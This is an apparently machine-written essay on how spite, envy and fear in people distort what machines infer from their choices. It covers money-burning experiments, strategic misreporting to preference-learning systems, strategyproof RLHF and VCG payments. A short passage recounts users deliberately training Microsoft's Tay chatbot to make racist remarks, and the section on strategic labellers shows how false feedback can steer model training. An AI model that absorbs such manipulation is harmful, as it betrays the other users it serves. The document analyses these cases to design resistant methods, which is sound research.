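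The players' choice of targets suggests many had another motive. They burned richer players' money more, as envious people would. But those who had received no gifts burned money from gifts more heavily than money from bets. Neither Russell's formula nor Fehr and Schmidt's makes this distinction, because both count a pound the same wherever it came from. Zizzo and Oswald conclude that these players cared whether others deserved their money.

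All four players decided at once, so some may have burned others' money because they expected others to burn theirs. One player who had received a gift wrote of expecting to be "fried" by the others and frying them first. In a follow-up, *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo carried out only one randomly chosen player's decisions. Anyone whose decisions counted therefore had nothing to fear from the others, yet almost half of the players still burned money, destroying about 23 per cent of the others' earnings.

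Abbink and Sadrieh designed the original joy-of-destruction game to remove envy and desert as explanations (*The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, 2008). Forty students at Tilburg University earned money by evaluating magazine advertisements. After each round, each student could destroy up to 80 cents of an anonymous partner's earnings, at no cost. Both partners could expect to earn the same. When partners could see what the other had done, students destroyed money in 8.5 per cent of decisions. When chance also destroyed a random amount, so that partners usually couldn't tell who was responsible, the figure rose to 39.4 per cent.

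Students who had earned little destroyed no more than the others, which counts against envy. But because destruction was free, these choices show only whether a coefficient is negative. A student with a coefficient of −0.001 would destroy as readily as one with −1, and an indifferent student could go either way. A machine that adds up utilities would need the size of the coefficient.

### Secrecy

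Abbink and Sadrieh attribute the lower figure in the open version to fear of retaliation, since the same partners met in every round, but that can't be the whole explanation. In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, Abbink and Herrmann (2009) used a single-round game, so nobody could retaliate, and made players pay to destroy money. They still found more destruction when chance might have destroyed the money anyway. A review by Jeon and Mago (2026), in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, gives the figures as 25.8 per cent when this was possible and 10 per cent when it wasn't. People seem to find it easier to do harm when someone or something else could be to blame.

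A group can provide the same cover. In *Nastiness in Groups*, Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues (2024) gave 795 Slovak university students €10 each and let them pay 50 cents to destroy €5 of someone else's money. They asked each student to choose what to do if the other side had decided not to destroy anything. A student who destroyed money in that case couldn't be acting from revenge or fear, and was creating inequality instead of reducing it. The table shows how many did so.

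| How students decided | Share choosing to destroy |
|---|---|
| Alone | 4% |
| In an anonymous group of three, with one member's choice picked at random for all | 13% |
| In a group of three whose members could see each other's choices | 7% |
| In a group of three, after discussion | 2% |

In an online version with 4,243 Slovak adults and smaller stakes, 13 per cent of participants burned money when alone and 21 per cent did so in an anonymous group. Bauer and colleagues regard this as unambiguous evidence of antisocial preferences. The evidence rules out envy but not pride, because burning also puts the player ahead.

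A machine that observes its principals may see less hostility than they feel. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combined the results of many experiments. In games where players could destroy each other's money, the rate of destruction was about 20 percentage points lower when uninvolved people could observe them, though this estimate rests on very few cases. Being observed by the victim made no clear difference.

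However, people are sometimes more hostile under partial secrecy than under complete secrecy. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment by Vorlaufer with 480 people in rural Namibia. When players had to tell the experimenter their decision in person, 15.8 per cent destroyed money, compared with 19.4 per cent when nobody could identify them and 29.8 per cent when they were anonymous only to each other.

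### Fear

Fear can make people who have no wish to hurt each other look hostile. In the first-strike game of Abbink and de Haan, which Jeon and Mago also review, two players build up earnings over several rounds, and one or both can pay to "deactivate" the other, which wipes out the other's earnings and prevents any counter-attack. The destruction rate was 77.8 per cent when both players had this power, but nobody used it when only one player had it.

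Simunovic and colleagues found a similar contrast in a one-round version. About half the players struck first when both could strike, compared with 4 per cent when only one could. When players could buy a defence instead, most of those who had struck before bought one. A machine could use the same test by offering to protect Alice from Bob and seeing whether she still wanted to hurt him.

Some people do still want to destroy others' money. Jeon and Mago report that 15.5 per cent and 11 per cent of players did so in other experiments where the victim could not retaliate. Prediger's study of Namibian herders also suggests that fear is only part of the explanation. Among herders who expected their partner to burn their money, 93 per cent of those from poor rangeland burned their partner's money, compared with 69 per cent of those from better land. Among those who expected no harm, 22 per cent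 from poor land and 7 per cent from better land did so.

How often people harm others varies widely between experimental games, which makes it hard to choose a machine's starting assumption about how spiteful people are. Across 95 studies with 24,086 participants, Karakostas and colleagues found that people harmed others in about 29 per cent of the decisions where they could. The average was 14 per cent in cooperation games that allowed players to punish each other and then hit back, and 60 per cent in "vendetta" games, where players take turns stealing from each other at a cost.

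People may also look more hostile than they are when the only thing they can do to another person is harm them. In a further experiment with 3,349 adults, Bauer and colleagues added an option to help the other person, who could do nothing in return, and found less destruction. Jeon and Mago report that players also destroyed less when they had another activity alongside the game, so some destruction may come from boredom. To infer how Alice feels about Bob, a machine should observe her when she could also help him or do something unrelated.

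### Punishment and mistakes

People also pay to harm others because of what those others have done. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Students played ten rounds in groups of four. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and could put any number of them into a common pot, which paid every member 0.4 tokens for each token in it. Each token contributed therefore cost its owner a net 0.6 tokens and earned the group 1.6 in total. Players then saw what the others had contributed and could pay one token to deduct three from any of them.

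In every city, students punished people who contributed less than they did. In some, they also punished people who contributed as much as they did or more, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. It was most common in Muscat and Athens and least common in Boston. Where it was common, groups cooperated less. Contributions averaged 90 per cent of the tokens in the most cooperative city and 29 per cent in the least.

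Punishing a cooperator cost the same as punishing a free-rider, so a machine that looked only at costs would assign a coefficient below −1/3 to anyone who punished, including someone who only wanted a free-rider to start contributing. To tell the two apart, it must also consider what the target did earlier. Even antisocial punishment may not be spite. Players who had lost tokens to punishment in one round tended to punish cooperators more in the next, which suggests revenge. They didn't know who had punished them, so they may sometimes have punished the wrong person.

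People may have mixed motives for punishing free-riders. Johnson, Dawes and colleagues (2009) gave people random incomes and let them reduce each other's. Those who showed a stronger preference for equality were also more willing to punish free-riders in a separate game. They may harm others to promote equality, without ill will toward anyone in particular.

Explanations can reduce people's wish to punish. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment that Takahashi and Tanaka ran in Japan during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the government had asked shops to close temporarily. Participants paid to reduce donations to shops that stayed open, but when they learned that a shop was taking safety precautions or faced bankruptcy, these reductions fell back to their normal level. People also harm others as a protest. In an experiment by Grosch and Rau, workers who received no pay because of a discriminatory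 rule destroyed more of their co-workers' earnings, even though the co-workers had not made the rule.

Some harm comes from mistakes rather than spite. Zizzo and Oswald gave some groups an extra spoken explanation of the rules. Even among players who seemed to understand the game, 58 per cent of those who heard the explanation burned other players' money, compared with 67 per cent of those who didn't. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the second-highest bidder can hurt the winner by bidding more. Karakostas and colleagues left such auctions out of their analysis because they couldn't separate spite from confusion about how the auction works.

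To keep these motives apart, a machine needs more terms than Russell's single coefficient. Jeon and Mago propose a formula for someone who decides whether to destroy another person's money. In simplified notation, it is

U = m + s + ad + bDd + rd

Here d is 1 if the person destroys and 0 otherwise, m is the person's own money, and s depends on how the two people's earnings compare. The number a is the pleasure of the act itself, b is the pleasure from each unit of damage D, and r is the wish to retaliate against the other person for what they did or might do. Russell's spite corresponds to b. Someone who has only a would be just as happy to press a button that did nothing, as long as they believed it worked.

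The machine can't infer all these terms from one choice. If Alice pays 50 cents to destroy €5, it learns only that a + 5b + r, plus any change in s, is at least 0.5. To separate the terms, it has to see how her choices vary with the damage, the starting positions and the other person's conduct. The table lists some changes that would distinguish the main motives.

| Why Alice harms Bob | What would stop her |
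|---|---|
| To gain something for herself | Getting the same gain without harming him |
| Out of fear | Protection from him |
| To punish him | Learning that he had a good excuse |
| To catch up with him | Becoming as well off as he is |
| By mistake | An explanation of what her action does |
| For its own sake | None of these |

Pride could also survive all these tests, because Alice may want a bigger lead even after she has caught up.

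### What machines have inferred

Self-driving cars provided an early use for this kind of inference. Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Social Behavior for Autonomous Vehicles*, described each driver by an angle φ, which psychologists call social value orientation. The driver maximises

cos φ × own reward + sin φ × the other driver's reward

An angle of zero means the driver is selfish, 45 degrees means both rewards count equally, and a negative angle means the driver gains from the other's loss. The car estimates the angle by comparing what a driver does with what drivers at different angles would do in the same situation. Schwarting and colleagues report that this gave 25 per cent less error in predicting drivers' paths.

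The caring coefficient is the tangent of φ. Both Alices have an angle of about 8 degrees, so the method would treat them as the same person. This is harmless for a car that only has to predict whether Alice will let it merge, since the two would drive alike. A machine designed to serve Alice but ignore her envy needs more than a prediction of her behaviour.

Observing the same people in different groups, as Villin and Dimitrakakis do, could help show whether Alice works late because she likes the work or because she wants to outdo Bob. But if her care and envy are both directed at Bob, both are present only when he is, so comparing him with strangers would still require assuming that she envies everyone equally.

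### What a machine gets wrong if it assumes selfishness

Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard method for learning rewards from behaviour, looks for the reward that best explains someone's choices. The reward it finds depends on which ones the designer allows. The following examples come from the models' definitions, not from published experiments.

Suppose Alice has a coefficient of −0.2 and can pay 50 cents to destroy €5 of Bob's money. Destroying it is worth 50 cents to her, after the cost. In the noisy-choice model that Gölz and colleagues use, with β set to 2 per euro, she destroys it 73 per cent of the time. A machine that assumes she cares only about her own money would expect her to do so at most half of the time, however consistent it assumes her choices are. Its best explanation is that she chooses at random. If it applies that conclusion to her other choices, it will learn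 nothing from them about her tastes in food or holidays.

A more flexible machine could learn that Alice likes Bob's bank balance to be low, and treat this as a private taste like her liking for coffee. It would correctly predict her choices about his account, but not that she would also object to his promotion. It also couldn't exclude her hostility from its decisions, because it wouldn't have inferred that she was hostile.

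Assuming that people are selfish can also make a machine miss kindness. If a father turns down a better-paid job to look after his sick child, the machine may decide that he values free time. It might then offer him an afternoon of golf instead of help with the child.

A machine that allows for spite but not for fear makes the opposite error. Suppose Alice and Bob are indifferent to each other's well-being but strike first because each fears the other, and the machine concludes that each puts a weight of −0.5 on the other's well-being. Suppose it then divides ten units between them and Carol, whom nobody dislikes, to maximise the sum of their utilities, with each person's well-being equal to the logarithm of their share. It gives Carol 5 units and the other two 2.5 each. If it had recognised their fear, it would have given everyone about 3.33 units and could have offered Alice and Bob protection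 from each other.

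## Why principals mislead the machine, and how spite changes the incentive

A machine can mistake fear for spite, but people can also mislead it on purpose by acting or answering as if they wanted something else. A sole principal gains nothing from this, but one of several can gain at the others' expense. A spiteful principal benefits from both their own gain and the others' loss.

### When both people exaggerate

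In the earlier example, options A, B and C are worth (0.6, 0.4, 0) to one person, Alice, and (0, 0.4, 0.6) to the other, Bob. Suppose the machine asks both people for these numbers and picks the option with the highest total. The payoffs come from Fickinger and colleagues, but the game derived from them here appears in neither 2020 paper.

If both are honest, B wins with a total of 0.8 and each person gets 0.4. Suppose Alice exaggerates by moving all 0.4 of B's value to A and reports (1, 0, 0). A then wins with a total of 1, and she gets 0.6 while Bob gets nothing. Moving anything over 0.1 would have been enough. If Bob exaggerates too, A and C tie, the machine tosses a coin, and each person gets 0.3 on average.

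Each person gains by exaggerating, whatever the other does. If Bob is honest, exaggerating raises Alice's payoff from 0.4 to 0.6, and if he exaggerates, it raises hers from 0 to 0.3. Both therefore exaggerate and end up worse off than if both had been honest. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose Alice and Bob each have a caring coefficient of −0.5 towards the other and report overall utility. Alice's honest report is (0.6, 0.2, −0.3) and Bob's is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.6). B still wins, with a total of 0.4 against 0.3 for each of the other options, so spite doesn't change the machine's choice here when both principals report honestly. The table shows how spite changes their incentives to do so.

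| Coefficient towards each other | Both honest | Lone exaggerator | Honest person facing an exaggerator | Both exaggerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.15 |

The gain from being the only one to exaggerate doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, while the gain from mutual honesty over mutual exaggeration halves from 0.1 to 0.05. A lie half as big also works, because moving just over 0.05 from B to A is now enough. At a coefficient of −1, mutual honesty has no advantage, since whatever one person gains the other loses.

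Goodwill weakens the incentive to mislead. With goodwill at 0.5, Alice no longer gains by exaggerating when Bob is honest, though she would still exaggerate if she expected him to, because she would get 0.45 instead of 0.3. At 1, the two have identical utilities, so neither has any reason to mislead the machine, as in the game with one principal.

People who deal with each other repeatedly have another reason to be honest. Suppose Alice and Bob face a new decision like this every week, and a single lie would lead both to exaggerate from then on. By lying, an indifferent Alice gains 0.2 once and loses 0.1 every week afterwards, so she stays honest if each week matters to her at least two-thirds as much as the one before. A spiteful Alice gains 0.4 and then loses only 0.05 a week, so each week would have to matter at least eight-ninths as much as the one before to keep her honest.

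### Gibbard's theorems

Two theorems by the philosopher Allan Gibbard severely limit a designer's chances of finding a cleverer rule that nobody can exploit. They concern procedures that turn people's moves into one of a finite number of outcomes. Elections are the usual example, but Fickinger and colleagues point out that demonstrations followed by the machine's response also fit the description.

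The papers call such a procedure straightforward if everyone has a course of action that is best for them whatever the others do. This is what strategyproof means here. Gibbard's theorem of 1973 covers procedures that leave nothing to chance. In the July paper's version, if people care little enough about their own demonstrations, only two kinds of procedure are straightforward:

- a dictatorship, in which one person chooses among the possible outcomes;
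- a "duple", which can produce only two outcomes, whatever people do.

Gibbard's 1978 theorem, which allows chance, shows that a straightforward procedure must be a random mixture of duples and "unilateral" games, in which one person picks from a set of lotteries over outcomes. This version assumes that each available demonstration is the best choice for some range of possible preferences, not just for one exact set of preferences.

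Letting a randomly chosen person decide is therefore strategyproof, but in the example it recovers none of the loss caused by exaggeration. Alice would choose A and Bob would choose C, so each could expect 0.3, the same as when both exaggerate.

The theorems apply whatever someone's reasons for preferring one outcome to another, so they cover spiteful people as well as selfish ones. They assume that people might hold a wide range of preferences, and one way around them is to assume a narrower range. Suppose Alice, Carol and Bob share a thermostat and are most comfortable at 20, 21 and 23 degrees. If the machine sets the temperature to the average of their reports, honest reports give 21.3 degrees, but Alice can get exactly 20 by reporting 16. If it uses the median, honest reports give 21, and nothing Alice reports can bring the temperature closer to 20. *Truthful Univariate Estimators* starts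 from the observation that people who want to pull an estimate towards their own value can manipulate the average but not the median.

The median also limits what spite can do. Suppose discomfort grows with the square of the distance from a person's ideal, and Alice has a coefficient of −0.5 towards Bob and none towards Carol. Her overall utility is highest at 17 degrees, where she is chilly but Bob is much colder. Under averaging, she would report 7 degrees to bring the thermostat down to 17, but the median rule would keep it at 21.

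This protection depends on each person having a single favourite temperature and liking others less the further they are from it. That pattern survives mild spite but not strong spite. With a coefficient of −2, Alice likes a temperature better the further it is from 26 degrees in either direction, so her best report depends on what the others say. Fickinger and colleagues reject this way of avoiding the theorems because, even without spite, real tasks often have several good solutions with bad ones in between.

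### Misleading a machine that watches

Fickinger and colleagues show that people can work out which lie to tell when the machine uses feature matching, a common way to learn from demonstrations. The machine records each demonstration's feature counts, such as how many steps someone took on each kind of ground. It then averages these counts across everyone's demonstrations and looks for a reward that would lead it to produce the same averages itself.

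Anyone who knows this can work backwards. To make the average match Alice's ideal counts, her demonstration should have

N × (her ideal counts) − (the sum of everyone else's counts)

For example, suppose a robot will take 40 steps, Alice wants it to spend 22 of them in the sun, and Bob has demonstrated 10. If she honestly demonstrates 22, the average is 16. If she demonstrates 2 × 22 − 10, or 34, the average is 22. If Alice knows that Bob hates the sun and raises her target to 25 out of spite, she must demonstrate 40, so adding 3 steps to the target adds 6 to the demonstration. With N people, each step added to the target adds N steps to the demonstration, until she runs out of steps.

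Her perfect lie may be physically impossible, so the algorithm looks for the possible demonstration whose counts come closest. It searches over the probabilities of being in each state and taking each action at each moment, keeping them consistent with how the world moves. This is a least-squares problem with linear constraints, which a computer can solve in polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The liar must know how the machine learns and what the others will demonstrate. Few people would know that exactly, but a rough guess is often enough to show which way to exaggerate.

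In the July experiment, Fickinger and colleagues used a five-by-six grid with three features and 40 steps. The second person's reward weights on the features were (0.9, 1, 0). When the first person's weights were (1, 0, 0), the second person did best by demonstrating honestly, but when they were (0, 0, 1), the solver found a misleading route that served the second person better. People whose tastes overlap therefore have less reason to mislead the machine.

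Spite could remove that overlap. If each person in the first pair had a coefficient of −0.5 towards the other, the first person's weights would become (0.55, −0.5, 0) and the second person's (0.4, 1, 0). The first person, previously indifferent to the second feature, would dislike it because the second person likes it. The solver might then find a lie that benefits the liar in this pair too, though neither paper tested this case.

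### Work that matters to the person doing it

Both 2020 papers propose to learn from work that has real consequences for the people who do it. Someone who stacks shelves badly to mislead a watching robot has to live with badly stacked shelves. Fickinger and colleagues call a mechanism collegial if people are responsible for a large enough share of the rewards through their own actions. Each person i then chooses a demonstration τ_i to maximise

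β R_i(τ_i) + the expected value of R_i(τ_R)

Here τ_R is what the machine does after seeing everyone's demonstrations, and β measures how much a person's own work matters relative to the machine's. If β is zero, a person loses nothing by giving a misleading demonstration.

Suppose rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M. The December paper states that every mechanism is then straightforward if β is greater than M. It gives no proof, but the reasoning for a single step is short. A person who does anything other than their favourite action loses at least 1 unit of reward, which counts as at least β. Influencing the machine can gain them at most M. If β is greater than M, a lie therefore loses more than it can gain, whatever the machine does with the demonstrations. But if the machine acts for T steps, its behaviour can be worth up to T × M, so the same reasoning requires β to be greater than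 T × M.

For rewards that aren't whole numbers, the bound is M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best reward and their next best. In the three-option example, M is 0.6 and γ is 0.2, so β must be greater than 3.

A smaller β still makes people less likely to have a reason to vote tactically. Fickinger and colleagues consider three people voting for one of three options, with ties settled at random and each person's payoffs adding up to 1. A third of all possible payoffs would give someone a reason to vote tactically when β is zero, but only a ninth would when β is 1.

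The calculation behind these figures is simple. Alice's vote matters in a troublesome way only if the other two vote for her second and third choices. If she votes for her favourite, all three options tie and she can expect one third. If she votes for her second choice, it wins. With β at zero, she therefore votes tactically if her second choice is worth more than a third to her. With β at 1, she must also pay the difference between her favourite and her second choice. If her payoffs are (0.6, 0.4, 0), she would gain 0.07 by switching and lose 0.2, so she votes honestly. For any β, the same calculation gives a manipulable share of

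1 / (3(1 + 2β))

At a β of 10, this is 1 in 63. It never reaches zero, because some people barely prefer their favourite to their second choice and so lose almost nothing by switching.

In the December grid experiment, one person was always honest and the other was strategic. The strategic person became honest once β exceeded about 100, and the total payoff then rose significantly.

The July paper gets a similar effect by making people work for longer. Each person controls the robot for T turns, and the robot then makes one choice, picking the option most people seem to favour. Fickinger and colleagues show that this vote is strategyproof when T is greater than 2C/ε, provided that nobody's best payoff exceeds C and everyone's best option beats their second best by more than ε. With a C of 0.6 and an ε just under 0.2, each person would need about six turns.

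If the robot went on to make a hundred choices, a lie could gain a hundred times as much, and people would need about 600 turns. The paper acknowledges that demonstrations matter less the more often the robot acts afterwards. A family would have plenty to gain by misleading a household robot that watches them for a week and then works for them for ten years.

### What the Tay example shows

Fickinger and colleagues apply the idea to Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users trained to make racist remarks in 2016. They note that these users knew they could manipulate the system, whereas ordinary chat logs would have come from people who weren't trying to. They argue that the problem would not have occurred if Tay had learned from people's work accounts instead of anonymous Twitter accounts, because users would have faced worse consequences for profanity.

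Work accounts probably would have kept out most of the abuse, but for a different reason than the one in the formula. In the formula, people lose out when their demonstrations misrepresent what they want, whereas at work they can be penalized for abuse even when it is sincere. A user who enjoyed seeing others insulted would have had to hide this, and Tay would have learned a false, though more pleasant, preference. In the experiments, people destroyed more of a partner's money when the loss could be blamed on chance, which suggests that anonymity brings out real hostility as well as pranks. A machine needs different protections against the two, because penalizing lies doesn't deter sincere hostility.

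### Does collegial work survive spite?

The bound on β comes from comparing the smallest possible loss from lying with the largest possible gain. This comparison doesn't require people to be selfish, so R_i can be an overall utility. But spite increases the largest possible gain. The figures below are derived from the December paper's formula.

Suppose the machine serves five people and can give each of them a well-being between 0 and 10. If Alice is indifferent to the others, her utility also runs from 0 to 10. If she puts a coefficient of −0.5 on each other person's well-being, her utility runs from −20, when she gets 0 and they each get 10, to 10, when she gets 10 and they get 0. The range grows from 10 to 30. If her own work affects only herself, a lie may still lower her utility by as little as 1, so β must be greater than 30 instead of 10.

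For hostility of strength h among N people, the range is M(1 + h(N − 1)), so even a faint dislike can matter in a large group. With 1,001 people and a coefficient of −0.01, the required β is eleven times what it would be without hostility.

Concern for status raises the required β much less. If Alice instead puts a weight k of 1 on her lead over the others' average, the range is again 30, but a lie that lowers her well-being by 1 unit also lowers her lead by 1 unit, so β must exceed 15. However large k becomes, the required β stays below twice its original level.

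The bound is a safe level and doesn't measure how tempted people are to lie. Kind people had less reason to lie in the exaggeration game, but kindness can raise the bound as much as spite does, since a coefficient of 0.5 towards four other people also gives a range of 30.

If Alice's work affects the others too, her utilities can differ by as little as half a unit, so in the worst case β must be greater than 60. But in the three-option example, spite is less of a problem when Alice's work affects Bob as well as herself. Demonstrating B instead of A lowers an indifferent Alice's utility by 0.2 and a spiteful Alice's by 0.4, because it also helps Bob. The machine's choice can change the spiteful Alice's utility by 0.9, so β must be greater than 2.25, compared with 3 if she were indifferent. If her work affected only herself, spite would raise the requirement to 4.5.

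The machine learns Alice's own tastes from work that affects only her, but not how she feels about Bob. If everyone is honest and the machine adds up the tastes it has learned, it leaves her spite out, although that spite still gave her a reason to lie. If her work also affects Bob, it can reveal her spite too, and a machine that adds up overall utilities then acts on both her tastes and her spite.

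### Honest spite and pretended spite

A mechanism that makes people honest therefore doesn't protect the people they dislike. Suppose only Alice is spiteful in the three-option example, Bob is indifferent to her, and both report their utilities truthfully. Option A totals 0.6, and option B totals 0.8 minus 0.4 times the strength of Alice's spite. Once that strength exceeds 0.5, the machine chooses A and Bob gets nothing, just as he did when an indifferent Alice exaggerated.

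An indifferent Alice could also get A by pretending to be spiteful. Even kind people may have a reason to pretend they care less than they do. Suppose the machine is dividing ten units between Alice and Bob, and each person's well-being is the logarithm of their share. Alice is indifferent to Bob, and the machine asks Bob for his caring coefficient towards her before it divides the units. If his true coefficient is a positive number c, he gets the division he likes best by claiming c − 1.

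For example, if Bob's coefficient is 0.5, he gets 4 units by telling the truth. If he claims to be spiteful, with a coefficient of −0.5, he gets 6.67, the amount he would have kept if he had divided the units himself. The machine already counts Alice's well-being once on her own behalf, and Bob cancels this by reporting a coefficient 1 lower than his true one. If he is indifferent to Alice's well-being, he claims −1 and gets everything.

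A machine that relied on false claims of hostility would overestimate how hostile people are. A collegial mechanism would help here, because Bob would have to back up his claim with work, giving something up to harm someone he is fond of. People also have reasons to understate their hostility. Some are ashamed of it, and a rule that gave hostile preferences no weight would reward people for hiding them.

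### Strategic feedback on language models

Developers who train language models on people's judgements face the same difficulties. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that the people who label a model's answers may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses what strategic labellers can do and how a training method might resist them.

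In this model, each of k labellers compares n fixed pairs of answers. A labeller's reward is a weighted sum of known features of an answer, and their choices are somewhat noisy. A strategic labeller picks a false set of weights and labels every pair as if those weights were real. A method is strategyproof if such lies never raise a labeller's expected reward, and ε-strategyproof if they raise it by at most ε.

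Kleine Buening and colleagues give a small example in which a method that maximises the labellers' total reward fails this test. One labeller cares only about the first of two features, and the other only about the second. Answer a has 0.5 of each feature, while answer b has 0.75 of the first and none of the second. With honest labels, the method picks answer a, whose total reward is 1 against 0.75 for answer b. If the first labeller pretends to dislike the second feature as much as she likes the first, answer a's total falls to 0.5 and the method picks answer b. Her own reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

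The paper doesn't discuss spite, but the false weights in this example, (1, −1), are the true weights of someone with a coefficient of −1 towards the other labeller, so the machine would receive the same labels from a labeller who lies as from a spiteful one who labels honestly. If the second labeller is slightly different, the same lie also works against a method that maximises the reward of the worst-off labeller.

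In a second example, one labeller does the others great harm by claiming to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody, including herself. Her lie tips the choice from an answer the others value highly to one that is worth nothing to them and that she likes only slightly more. Her gain can be arbitrarily small. A labeller who is indifferent to the others might not bother to lie for so little, but a spiteful one would enjoy their loss and might lie even if she gained nothing else.

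### The price of a strategyproof method

Kleine Buening and colleagues then prove that a strategyproof method, which fully protects against misreporting, achieves in the worst case at most 1/k of the best possible total reward, where k is the number of labellers. With ten labellers, such a method can lose nine-tenths of that reward, however much data the developer collects.

The proof turns the training problem into an election and applies Gibbard's theorems. Suppose each of k labellers has a different favourite, worth 1 to that labeller and almost nothing to the others, and they all share a second choice worth almost 1 to each. The shared choice has a total value of almost k, while a random dictator always picks somebody's favourite, for a total of about 1. A duple can produce only two outcomes, so it will usually miss the shared choice if there are many candidates for it. Option B was a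 small example of the same problem.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe strategyproof methods as, in effect, offering each participant a menu of possible machine behaviours and giving them their favourite. Each menu depends only on what the other participants report, so nobody can enlarge their own by lying. A spiteful participant's favourite may be the behaviour that hurts someone else.

They also find that ordinary pooled training can become strategyproof as people's choices become perfectly consistent, provided each person's share of the labels is the same for every question. The trained model then has the same average effect as letting a randomly chosen person decide, so it has all the waste of a random dictatorship. The finding doesn't contradict Kleine Buening and colleagues, whose examples concern methods that estimate each labeller's reward separately and then try to maximise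 the total or the minimum.

### A method that uses medians

To avoid the worst case, Kleine Buening and colleagues add an assumption about what the machine can do. It must be able to set the average level of each feature independently of the others, anywhere between a minimum and a maximum. Their algorithm, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has three steps:

1. Estimate each labeller's weights from that labeller's answers, with a margin of error. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes the observed answers most probable.)
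2. For each feature, take the median of the labellers' weights. The margins of error produce a range of possible medians.
3. Choose the behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians in that range.

Suppose first that the machine knows the reported weights exactly. Because it can set each feature separately, it turns a feature up to its maximum if the median weight is positive and down to its minimum if the median is negative. Honesty is therefore always a best strategy for a labeller. Reporting the wrong sign can only push a feature in the direction they don't want, and exaggerating a weight with the right sign changes nothing, because it can't move the median across zero.

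With limited data, estimation errors can flip a sign, so the method is only approximately strategyproof. The bound on what a labeller can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. It also depends on how well the comparisons cover every behaviour the machine might adopt, since a lie could push the machine towards any of them. Labellers may still exaggerate to keep noise from flipping a sign, but Kleine Buening and colleagues show that this doesn't make the outcome worse for the group.

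This model also fits labellers who care how others fare. If everyone's well-being is a weighted sum of the features, so is a spiteful labeller's overall utility, and the proof of honesty still applies. But spite can weaken the guarantee by making the weights larger. In the example with five people and coefficients of −0.5, the weights can triple. The error bound contains the factor 2 + e^x + e^(−x), where x is the largest reward an answer can have. If x rises from 1 to 3, this factor rises from 5.1 to 22.1, and the developer needs about 19 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. This is a worst case calculated from the paper's formula, and the real effect could be much smaller.

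A fixed weighted sum of the original features can't represent envy without pride, because in Fehr and Schmidt's formula the weight on another person's money changes sign or disappears depending on who is ahead. It can't represent a concern for rank either. Wojtowicz and colleagues, who also assume weighted sums, note that a designer can add features to capture such patterns. To do so, the designer must know in advance which comparisons with others matter to the people involved.

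The assumption that the machine can set each feature separately is more restrictive. It fails when the machine must divide ten units between Alice and Bob, since more for her means less for him. It also fails when the machine can choose only one of A, B and C. Scarcity gives even people who are indifferent to each other a reason to mislead the machine, and the method's guarantees don't cover such cases.

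Where the assumption does hold, the median works like a majority vote on each feature, so two people's weak dislikes can override a third person's strong need, as happened in the earlier vote against Carol. If she puts a weight of 1 on having her office heated, and Alice and Bob each put −0.1 on it out of spite, the sum is 0.8 but the median is −0.1, so her office goes unheated even though all three report honestly.

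A larger group wouldn't necessarily correct this. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that the method approaches the best total as the number of labellers and comparisons grows, because the median of people's weights settles near the average. That holds if the weights are spread symmetrically around the average, but not in general. If a third of people put a weight of 1 on a feature and the rest put −0.1 on it, the median stays at −0.1 and the average at 0.27, however many people take part. This kind of lopsided distribution would arise if many people mildly disliked a few who had a lot at stake.

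## Payments that reward honesty, and why spite upsets them

Another method from economics keeps people honest by charging them for influencing the outcome. If people can value every option in money, and care only about what they get and pay, a machine can choose the option with the highest total value without giving anyone a reason to lie. Gibbard's theorems don't rule this out, because they allow for a much wider range of preferences. But even slight spite can break the method, because spiteful people also care what others pay. Unless a source is named, the worked examples below follow from the payment rules and are not published results.

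### Charging people for the loss they cause

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or VCG, takes its name from three economists. It has three steps:

1. Each person reports what every option is worth to them in money.
2. The machine chooses the option with the highest total.
3. Each person pays for the loss their report causes the others. This is the most the others could have had in total without that person, minus what they get from the chosen option.

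In the earlier example, options A, B and C are worth (0.6, 0.4, 0) to Alice and (0, 0.4, 0.6) to Bob. If both are honest, the machine chooses B. Without Alice it would have chosen C, which is worth 0.2 more to Bob, so she pays 0.2 and has 0.2 left. By the same reasoning, Bob also pays 0.2 and has 0.2 left. If Alice exaggerates by reporting (1, 0, 0), the machine chooses A and Bob gets nothing. She must then pay 0.6, which is the full value of A to her, so she has nothing left.

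This works in general because, after paying, Alice has

(her value for the chosen option) + (the others' reported value for it) − (the most the others could have had without her)

She can't affect the last term, so she wants the machine to maximise the sum of the first two, which it does if she reports honestly. This is true whatever the others report, so the mechanism is strategyproof.

The payments make Alice and Bob honest, but each ends up with 0.2, whereas each could expect 0.3 when both exaggerated to a machine that charged nothing. They benefit from the payments only if the money is spent on something useful to them. The machine can't give Alice's payment to Bob, because he would then gain by making her pay more.

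### Bidding for an hour of help

When the machine has one item to allocate, VCG becomes a second-price auction. Suppose Alice and Bob bid for an hour of an assistant's time, which is worth 10 to Alice and 6 to Bob. If both bid honestly, Alice wins and pays 6, the value Bob loses by going without, so her profit is 4.

*Open vs. Sealed* (2026), a paper on auctions among cryptocurrency traders, gives the standard argument for honest bidding. Someone who bids what the item is worth to them wins only when winning is profitable. Bidding more could only add wins at a loss, and bidding less could only forgo profitable ones.

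This argument is only about the bidder's own profit, but Bob's losing bid also sets Alice's price. If he knows she will bid 10, he can bid 9. He still loses, but she now pays 9 and her profit falls to 1. Since this costs him nothing, any negative caring coefficient gives him a reason to do it.

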